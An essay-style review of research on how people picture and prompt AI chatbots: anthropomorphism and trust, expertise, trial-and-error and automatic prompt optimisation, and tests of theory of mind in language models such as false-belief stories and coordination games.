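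Some of those expectations have since become safer. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more often fragmentary and less often polite. The largest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was that more prompts left ChatGPT to infer the requested action. A programmer might paste in only an error message, for example. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have updated their picture of what the system can work out. That seems plausible, though users may also have become lazier, and the comparison does not show whether the shorter prompts worked as well. If they did, the expectation that a chatbot would take a hint as a person would, which was mistaken in 2023, had become fairly accurate by 2025.

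Expecting a chatbot to act like a person causes more trouble when it does something no person would do. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. People with a background in computer science, or who used language models heavily, took the nonsense for an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had produced it of its own accord. They found this uncanny, and it made them more afraid of AI in general.

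Dreyfuss and Raux found that strange mistakes can also put people off a good product. They worked with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matched each user's question to the closest one in a prepared set and displayed the vetted answer. Most of its answers were very useful, but sometimes it matched the wrong question. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where in the car to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while a reply about the best brand of baby food would be equally useless and much odder.

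About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real examples of mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. Half saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally unhelpful. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the group that saw reasonable mistakes. If a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, we would be right to doubt their competence. But someone who knew that Dewey worked by matching questions could guess that it had found the wrong match, and might reword the question.

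### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether a less human-like presentation leads to better decisions. Participants assigned maths questions either to an AI or to randomly chosen people. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard questions right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants practised on 60 questions, seeing after each one whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final decision for each difficulty level.

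One group used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used the same AI, but the instructions called it a "black box" and described it without any reference to a human. Participants in the Morgan group gave both types of question to the AI more often (34%, compared with 15% in the black-box group) and chose the best policy less often (55%, compared with 73%).

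These groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and they were the second sample. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants in the black-box group gave everything to the AI, but that group did not choose the best policy more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample had misjudged how hard the questions were for humans, so they labelled the difficulty more clearly the second time. Using the AI for everything was also not much worse than the best policy. With ten questions of each type, it would give 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

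Explaining how a system works may change less than this result suggests. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant. Some had a functional picture of the assistant (what it does) and others a structural one (how it works). How they controlled the assistant depended mainly on what they needed at the moment, how good its suggestions seemed and their own taste in style, and less on their picture of it.

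These studies suggest that an accurate picture of a chatbot is useful, and that picturing it as a person can be worse than using a simpler picture. The parent with the car seat, for example, would have done better to think of Dewey as an index. How well the human picture works depends on what the user is trying to predict. Imagining how a person would read "Shorten the report as we agreed" is still a good way to find the ambiguity in it, but it is much less reliable to predict what a chatbot will get right from what a person of its apparent ability would.

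## Ways of getting good results without modelling the model

If a mistaken picture of a chatbot can do harm, users might do better without one. They can try this in at least four ways: relying on their knowledge of the subject, trying one prompt after another and keeping what works, having software write the prompt, or leaving the chatbot to find out what it needs. Anyone who thinks prompting requires theory of mind can respond that in all four cases some person or program still has to work out what the model has and lacks.

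That response is more convincing in some cases than in others. How much these cases weaken the argument also depends on whether "users need to model the model" means that they need to do it for any success, for reliable success on unfamiliar tasks, or for better results on average.

### Knowing the subject

The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *LLMs reward expertise* that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject of the prompt. His example is a conversation about the Jacobian conjecture between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT. The conjecture is that a polynomial function that turns one set of numbers into another is always reversible if it meets a certain condition. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

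In Goedecke's account, Tao made several leaps unaided and almost never took ChatGPT's advice about where to go next, whereas Fortune (2026) described mathematicians as reduced to shepherds, watching AI settle one question after another. Tao's messages were very short and responded to the gist of each answer, not to every point in it. When an answer looked wrong, he wrote things like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for" instead of contradicting it directly. ChatGPT's answers were also much more concise than the ones Goedecke gets from GPT-5.6 Sol on mathematical questions. Goedecke thinks Tao's messages signalled expertise, which led the model to write as if for a mathematician.

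So expertise could help in two ways that don't require a view about what the model knows. An expert's wording may unintentionally bring out an expert-level answer, and the expert can then pick out the idea that matters and notice what looks wrong. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the user given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was. A doctor would probably have mentioned it out of habit.

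Goedecke chose this conversation because it was impressive, and one conversation can't show how much expertise matters in general. Anthropic has much more data on the effect of wording. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate the years of education needed to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the responses. The averages for prompts and responses had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. In both cases, one average accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other.

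The match between prompts and responses may come from what people ask about, so it doesn't establish Appel and colleagues' suggestion that how people prompt the AI determines how effective it can be. Conversations about software averaged 13.8 years for both prompts and responses, while those about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 and 9.4. A country whose users ask more about software would have higher averages for both, even if wording had no effect on the responses.

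A response that takes more education to understand isn't always better. Claude estimated that it succeeded in 61% of the software conversations and 78% of the everyday ones. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because people there attempted harder tasks. US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher success rates, but this relationship disappeared when Appel and colleagues controlled for other factors. If Claude does match its users' level, a doctor who uses clinical language to ask for a leaflet may get one that patients can't follow.

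Goedecke's own advice suggests that users still do some modelling, but of the system. In an earlier post, *Using LLMs effectively isn't about prompting*, Goedecke wrote that the most important thing is a good sense of what models do well and badly, and recommended learning this from a technical understanding of the models and many hours of use. Tao may well have a system model of this kind. Tao's mild objections, for example, could come from having seen chatbots give in too readily when a user flatly contradicts them.

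Experts can often get a good answer by writing as they would to a colleague, which refutes the claim that users must model the model to have any success at all. Tao's use of ChatGPT on a newly discovered counterexample may also count against the claim that they must do so for unfamiliar tasks, but we don't know what he was assuming about ChatGPT at the time. Goedecke points out that most people have this kind of expertise in some areas and not in others.

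### Trying things and seeing what happens

People without expertise can still write something, look at the result, change a few words and keep the change if the result improves. Jahani, Manning and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the benefit of a better model comes from adjustments like these. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to copy a picture by describing it to an OpenAI image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Everyone had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, with no instruction in how to write them. Software scored each picture by its similarity to the target, and people who scored in the top fifth could earn an $8 bonus.

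The people with DALL-E 3 made closer copies. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and more often kept and refined what they had written before. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. If Q is the average similarity to the target, then:

model effect = Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 group's prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, DALL-E 2 group's prompts)

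prompting effect = Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 3 group's prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 group's prompts)

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain, and the prompting effect was 0.0079, or 48%. The DALL-E 3 group's prompts had no clear advantage when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2. Those users had apparently adapted to something that only the newer model could do.

Prompting accounted for half of the gain, but the whole gain was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Prompting also mattered much less in a second experiment, in which 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary clients, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but the better model accounted for 93% of the gain and the prompts for about 7%, which was not statistically significant.

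The people copying pictures had ideal conditions for trial and error because they could see the target and got a new result after every prompt. They could see immediately if a roof was the wrong colour, whereas the charity worker would have to check a summary against the report to find what was missing. According to MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment, the researcher David Holtz thinks the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. The experiment did not test anyone's theory of mind, though expressing ideas clearly sounds like a social skill.

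It is less clear that people can learn prompting from a course. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop in April 2024 on techniques such as including examples of good answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning and revising a prompt repeatedly. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short social media post about a medical article. Their average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, though a change that small could be chance.

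Four academics then scored the posts for accuracy and depth, without knowing which came after the workshop. Scores for posts about an article on psychiatric hospitalisation rose from −1.31 before the workshop to −0.69 after it, while scores for posts about an article on gun violence fell from 0.13 to −0.62. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have suited one article better than the other.

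A simpler explanation is that one half of the journalists wrote better posts than the other half. Each journalist covered one article before the workshop and the other after it, so the people who wrote the higher-scoring posts on hospitalisation had also written the higher-scoring posts on gun violence. Averaged over the two articles, scores fell by less than 0.1 points after the workshop. The training may still have had an effect that the study was too small to detect, since the researchers calculate that they would have needed 222 participants. They also had no untrained group for comparison.

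The journalists also wrote their second posts without knowing how accurate their first ones were. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such feedback matters a great deal. They re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI systems on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. They looked at synergy, meaning how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone. In a typical study, people answered about 30 questions in one session, had no practice, and never learned the right answers.

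Synergy averaged −0.17 standard deviations without feedback on the right answers and 0.12 with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it). This makes sense, because feedback lets people find out whether a convincing explanation usually comes with a right answer. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

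The response that modelling has moved works well here. From feedback, people mostly learn when to rely on the AI. In three studies with more detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people came to side with a better-performing AI if they had informative signals to learn from. These people were building a system model from experience. The people using DALL-E 3 may have learned only that longer descriptions tended to produce closer copies, which would be behaviour-reading.

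Longer experience may work the same way. Anthropic (March 2026) reported that long-standing users of Claude attempt higher-value tasks and get successful responses more often, and attributed this to habits and strategies these users have developed. Part of the difference could also be that people who get poor results stop using Claude.

People can evidently start with no idea how the model behaves and still do well, if they have several attempts and can recognise a good result. This only weakly challenges the claim about unfamiliar tasks, because the task becomes more familiar with each attempt as the user sees how the model goes wrong.

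### Letting software write the prompt

Software can also do the trial and error. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program tests many versions of a prompt on examples and keeps the best. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes some methods that rewrite only the instructions and others that choose which worked examples to include.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that rewrites instructions. It starts from a simple prompt, a set of examples, a way of scoring answers and a limit on the number of test runs. In outline, it works like this:

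1. Set some of the examples aside for comparing prompts, and score the original prompt on them.
2. Pick a prompt to improve. Any prompt with the best score so far on at least one of the comparison examples may be picked, and the more examples it leads on, the likelier this is.
3. Run that prompt on a few of the remaining examples. Record the model's reasoning, its answers, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
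4. Give these records to a language model, and have it work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If its score is higher than the old prompt's, keep it and score it on the comparison examples. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the limit is reached, then choose the prompt with the best average score on the comparison examples.

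Step 2 helps keep the search from getting stuck. Suppose prompt A scores best on seven of ten comparison examples, and prompt B scores best on the other three, which A gets wrong. A has the better average, but GEPA will still pick B about three times in ten, so later versions can build on whatever B does right.

One of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues optimised answers a question by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's much longer version explains that the first search has already used the original question, so repeating it is no use, and that the new search should look for whatever is still missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A program wrote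 this prompt, but it reads as if someone had considered what a newcomer to the task would need to know.

With Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by an average of 6% across six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer test runs. But because the original prompts were so basic, these results don't show that GEPA can beat a skilled person. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The developers of a customer-support system used GEPA to optimise prompts for models that evaluate the system's work, and checked the evaluations against those of human specialists. The optimised prompts did better than hand-written ones on every task, and on one task accuracy rose from 58% to 73%. But the developers call the hand-written prompts "starter" prompts, so more work by hand might have closed some of the gap.

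An optimiser can also find improvements that nobody would discover by imagining a human reader. *Optimization before Evaluation* mentions that Claude models have a preference for XML tags, labels in angle brackets that mark where each part of a text begins and ends. A human colleague would probably find them a nuisance.

Rewriting a prompt without examples or scores is much less reliable. Jahani and colleagues had GPT-4 secretly rewrite a third group of users' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. When users were copying pictures, the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture and often added details that didn't fit. When users were designing logos, many different details could be suitable, and the rewriting made no clear difference.

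Optimisers with feedback can also produce flawed prompts. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a system that maps school curricula and at first rewrote its own prompts. Chapter-specific material leaked into the prompts, so the developers went back to curating them by hand and cut the mathematics prompt from 1,544 words to 356, but they kept a science prompt that the software had written.

The language model in step 4 now clearly does some of the modelling, since it works out why the prompt failed. It is less clear that the people involved do any, because they only have to specify what a good answer is. That can still take plenty of work. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested a similar method, used between 100 and 300 examples for optimisation, and the customer-support developers relied on specialists' judgments. But a specialist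 can mark an answer as wrong without knowing what information the model lacked.

Someone also has to decide what information the system will receive. In the system with two searches, a person had arranged for the second step to receive a summary of the first step's findings. If they had left the summary out, rewriting the instructions could not have replaced it. Similarly, no optimiser would have found from the charity worker's report that the trustees were about to vote.

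Automatic optimisation is the best evidence against the claim that people need to model the model to succeed reliably on unfamiliar tasks. An engineer could apply GEPA to many new kinds of task while thinking little about what the model knows, as long as each came with examples and a way of scoring answers. The claim remains plausible for tasks that come up only once, because there is nothing to optimise on.

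### Leaving the work to the model

The remaining option is for the chatbot to get the missing information itself. With memory turned on, it may find the terms the charity worker settled on Tuesday. An agent with access to the user's email may find the agenda for the trustees' meeting, and a model can ask the user about anything still missing.

Models with better theory of mind should be better at this, and so more useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with four methods that raise models' scores on written theory-of-mind tests. Two are prompts that tell the model either to think ahead and reflect or to take the user's perspective. The other two retrain the model, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement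 learning to GPT-4o.

In tests with simulated users, none of the methods significantly improved results on practical tasks. On questions from ChatBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 83.2% to 83.4% at best, and all four versions of Llama did slightly worse than the original. Results for writing code and editing documents were no better. The methods did help GPT-4o with counselling and emotional support. In one set of counselling conversations, the two prompting methods each raised its overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Retraining Llama lowered its ethics ratings.

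The researchers then recruited 100 real people. Each chose a problem they could relate to, such as a job crisis or pressure at university, and discussed it with the chatbot for three rounds, ranking several anonymous answers in each. Participants ranked the "think ahead" version of GPT-4o first 29% of the time and ordinary GPT-4o first 22% of the time. A difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.52), and the rankings of the Llama versions showed even less sign of a preference (p = 0.94).

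Gong and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may already understand users well enough for most tasks, or methods designed for story-based tests may do little for live conversation. The study is less informative about prompting than it might have been, because the real users discussed only personal problems and did none of the practical tasks.

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues trained a model to anticipate users directly. At each turn, their assistant can ask a question, submit its latest draft as final, or write a new draft. After writing a draft, it predicts how the user would respond. If the predicted response sounds dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. During training, a larger model played the user and responded to every draft, including those the assistant had discarded, so that each prediction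 could be compared with a response.

On competition maths problems, the assistant solved 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. In coding it scored 51.1% against 48.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. A version that followed the same routine of planning, drafting and revising, but did not learn to predict responses, solved 77.8% of the maths problems, so most of the gain in maths probably came from the routine. But learning to predict responses raised the score in all six of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons. It also reduced the number of messages the simulated users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

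After training, the assistant asked no questions in maths and very few in coding, where the requests were nearly complete. In writing tasks, where the requests left most of the document open, about a third of its actions were questions. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the assistant to ask more often, its scores fell in all three subjects. A good assistant would presumably ask what "as we agreed" means, but not how to spell a name that appears throughout the report.

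These results may not carry over to people. The assistant and the simulated user were both Qwen3 models, and a person is probably harder to predict than a model from the same family. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. They also point out that when only the user knows a fact, an assistant predicting the user's response can only guess that fact, so it needs to ask the user for it.

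In this case, the software and the people who train it do the modelling instead of the user. That doesn't help the original argument, which was about what users have to do. If chatbots reliably found or asked for all the information they lacked, users who thought about what the model knew would have no advantage over users who didn't. That would refute even the weakest claim, that modelling the model improves results on average. None of the other three alternatives could refute that claim alone. Neither study shows that this has happened. Both used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and neither compared users who thought about the model with users who didn't.

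Users can get good results even with a mistaken picture of the system. Someone who types "Shorten the report as we agreed" with memory turned on may get the summary they wanted, even if they believe that every chatbot remembers every conversation.

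## What tests of theory of mind in language models show

A chatbot that has to find out for itself what its user left unsaid needs some way of tracking what other people know. Researchers mostly test language models for this with short stories, many of them based on the one about Sally and her marble. The stories are about invented characters, so a high score doesn't show that a model keeps track of what its own user knows. It also doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers, which has been the main subject of dispute since 2023.

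### Forty false-belief tasks

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski (2024) gave eleven models 40 newly written false-belief tasks. In some, as in Sally's story, an object moves while a character is away. In others, a character finds a container with the wrong label. To pass a task, a model had to get eight stories right: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of each. The older models passed no tasks. Two models from the GPT-3.5 generation passed 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

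The true-belief stories are meant to catch a shortcut. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out that a subject with no theory of mind might pass ordinary false-belief tasks by presuming that the main character will make a mistake. That subject would fail every task in Kosinski's version. A subject who guessed between two answers would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight stories right.

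A system without theory of mind would therefore need something better to reach 75%, most likely a large stock of learned links between wording and outcomes. Training text often describes people acting on what they last saw, so a model could learn that "while she was away" goes with the old location and "she watched him move it" with the new one. This would be behaviour-reading, with words as the cues. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, credit Kosinski with ruling out simple shortcuts but also want tests for associative learning, like those animal researchers have developed.

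Kosinski has a general reason to expect more than this. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, he argues that human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so a model that predicts the next word has to model those processes. That conclusion seems too strong. It would follow if there were no other way to predict words well, but that is the question at issue.

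### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to an early version of Kosinski's paper by changing small details in two of the stories. In shortened form, one original and its altered version go like this:

> **Original.** A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen this bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads the label.
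>
> **Altered.** A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic, so its contents are visible. Sam has never seen this bag before. She reads the label.

GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% for the original story, where that answer is right, and 95% for the altered story, where it is wrong because Sam can see the popcorn.

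With a different ending, about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, then traced it to an extra space in the prompt that put chocolate ahead. If the model understood Sam, the extra space should not have changed its answer.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It has scored over 99%, but it has probably memorised a table and not learned to multiply. (Ullman also has a view on which side must prove its case, which is a separate matter.)

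*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's later point that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks. This no longer matters much for GPT-3.5, the model Ullman tested, because it passed only a fifth of the tasks once Kosinski had added true-belief versions to all of them. Kosinski's own final results therefore largely support Ullman, but GPT-4's score of 75% still needs explaining.

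### 1,907 people and three models

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. They used several established tests and wrote new items for the published ones, so that a model could not pass just by memorising the old items. All the models and nearly all the people passed the false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints, and explaining odd remarks such as white lies and double bluffs.

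GPT-4 did worse than people on faux pas tests. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story, though the right answer is no. Strachan and colleagues examined 349 wrong answers from the two GPT models and found only two in which the model claimed that the speaker did know. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its low score had come from excessive caution.

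Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the correct answer to the key question is "no" in every story, so a program that always printed "no" would have done as well without any theory of mind. Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to answer as if characters were ignorant. Its score therefore overstated its ability, while another model's score on the same test was too low.

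Strachan and colleagues also tried Ullman-style alterations. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but 757 people also failed half of the alterations. This weakens the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind will find these changes trivial. People, too, may follow a familiar story to its usual ending or fail to think about what "transparent" implies.

### What became of the alterations

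Most of these failures have since disappeared. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the originals might now be in training data. They tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The middle column below shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to a correct answer about the character's belief. The last column shows the share of available points the four newer models earned together.

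| Change to the story | GPT-3.5, 2023 | Reasoning models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 0% | 94% |
| The character cannot read the label | 2% at most | 81% |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 2% | 94% |
| The character filled the container and wrote the label | 10% | 88% |
| Someone tells the character that the object will move | 0% | 100% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 0% | 13% |
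| The object moves from *on* one container to *on* another | 0% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column rests on only eight answers, but the pattern is clear enough. Reasoning seems to account for part of the improvement. On the five alterations that the newer models mostly passed, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability.

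The last two rows are harder to interpret. In one story, someone moved a flower from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that the returning character would look on the chest, but the flower was in the open and he could have seen it as soon as he looked. de Haan and colleagues suggest that people notice this because they picture the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes research that similarly attributes many such errors to weak knowledge of the physical world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

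That can't be the full explanation, because the same models coped with a transparent container when the question was about a label. Perhaps the label stories are more explicit that the contents are visible, as Ullman's were. Or perhaps the moving-object stories look so much like Sally's that they prompt the standard answer. Claude's remark about a "classic" task fits the second explanation, and so do some older results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another team. On a set of reworded Sally stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, scoring 39% on false-belief questions and 81% on true-belief ones. A system that always expected characters to be mistaken would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, so o1-preview's perfect false-belief score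 is less impressive than it looks.

The same caution applies to a result for GPT-5 in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers tested whether models suffer from the curse of knowledge, as people do, by telling each model where an object really was and asking for the probability that a character would look in each container. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object to be and nothing to its real location. GPT-4o gave the container the character believed in between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition. GPT-5 has clearly mastered this kind of question, but a fixed rule of always predicting that the character is mistaken would produce the same numbers.

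### Predicting a move and making one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't assume a language model that can predict what someone will do will use the prediction in deciding what to do next, as a person normally does. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting correctly what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's behaviour well to that agent. Most tests measure only literal theory of mind.

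Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move, say rock. After a few rounds, any sensible player would choose paper every time. With one point for a win, none for a tie and minus one for a loss, they measure how much a player gives away per round:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward the best possible player would get in round t, and rₜ is the reward the model got. The best player wins every round and random play averages a reward of zero, so random play has a regret of about 1.

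The largest Llama 2 model predicted its opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. Even when it predicted rock, it chose its own moves more or less evenly, and its regret was 0.97. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral, the best language model in this first experiment, had a regret of 0.54.

Riemer and colleagues also wrote a small conventional program that learns from the previous round which move scores best. Its regret was 0.08, far lower than any of the language models'. Nobody would say that program has a theory of mind, so good play in this game isn't evidence of one. Good prediction isn't evidence either, because language models learn in training to continue patterns such as a long run of "rock". The researchers would accept this, because they define both abilities by behaviour and don't require an explicit model of the other player. The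 experiment does show that a language model can predict the other player's moves well and still choose its own badly, though the models tested are now several generations old.

### Sour milk

A similar gap appears between answering a question about a belief and using that belief to answer something else. The SimpleToM benchmark is designed to measure this gap. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour and walks towards the till. A model could be asked whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. The first question is about her mental state, and the other two depend on it without mentioning it.

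*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on this benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50%. The model mostly predicted that people would act on facts they didn't know.

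Llama could do much better with help. A reminder of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing it a solved example instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can do more than their unaided scores suggest, but add that a model that improves with help may not have had all the required knowledge beforehand.

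Word association would explain this pattern quite well. "Sealed" is associated with not knowing, and "sour milk" with complaining or putting it back, so a system that answered each question from its nearest association would get the first right and the second wrong. A reminder would help by putting "she does not know" next to the question about what she will do. However, the gap does not hold generally. On OpenToM, another of the benchmarks, the three models did at most 8.5 points worse on the applied questions. These are small models, and their results provide little evidence about the best ones.

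### When somebody else's ignorance matters

The reminder in SimpleToM tells the model that a belief is relevant. Outside a test, the model has to notice this unprompted, and it has to work out whose knowledge matters. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game around this problem. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one player is a beekeeper and the other a baker, and the words are "hive", "oven", "honey" and "time". (This example is invented.) The best choice depends on who knows what:

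- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "honey", which has something to do with both.
- If only the beekeeper knows the other's profession, both should choose "oven". The baker has no reason to think of bees, and the beekeeper should realise this.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "time", a common word with no link to either.

The prompt states who knows what, so the players don't have to guess. Across 14 models, the success rate was typically 20% to 30% in the second version and lower still in the third. The most common mistake in the second version was for the beekeeper to choose "hive" or "honey" as if the baker knew about the bees. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, making the expected choice nearly every time in the first two versions, but it struggled in the third unless prompted to reflect on what the other player knew.

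Word association is enough to win the first version, as Rocca and colleagues acknowledge. The second is harder because changing only what the other player knows changes the right word. A system without theory of mind would need a ready-made rule, such as choosing the less informed player's word, and that rule would have to still work when the profession and vocabulary changed.

Gemini's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and the correct answers depended on which words it associated with each profession. The third version may also be hard for reasons other than theory of mind. A person might understand that neither player knows anything about the other and still not see why "time" is the obvious choice.

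### Looking for one coherent model

All these tests compare a model's answers with the right ones. Muchovej and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o's answers with each other, using their story about John and the fruit. If GPT-4o used a single causal model for all its answers, its predictions of John's actions should agree with its inferences about his beliefs and tastes.

For every combination of what the containers held, what John believed and what he liked, the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each action. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate from these probabilities what GPT-4o should infer about John's beliefs and desires from his actions. When they asked GPT-4o to make these inferences directly, its answers did not correlate positively with the calculated ones.

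In a second version, about a man choosing between films at a festival, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. A more lenient check on the film version compared the man's actual choice with the choice GPT-4o predicted from the mental states it had inferred. The two matched more than 80% of the time, but there were only two choices, and many different mental states lead to each. GPT-4o's answers also did not carry over from the fruit version to the film version, although the two problems have the same logical structure.

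This is some of the best evidence against theory of mind in a particular model, because it allows for the possibility that a machine's theory differs from ours. But it covers only one model, from May 2024, and the method requires access to the probabilities behind each answer, which some companies don't provide. If a newer model passed, that would be harder to explain without theory of mind than a high score on false-belief stories, because the model would have to learn its predictions and its explanations separately and have them match. That could still happen, since the people who wrote the training text presumably have coherent theories of mind, and a model might pick up some of that coherence from their writing.

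Researchers can also look inside the model. They can give it stories in which a character's belief is either true or false, record the activity of its internal units, and check whether that activity reveals which kind of story it was. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review that Ullman co-wrote, mentions a study that found such information, using material designed for single-neuron recordings in people.

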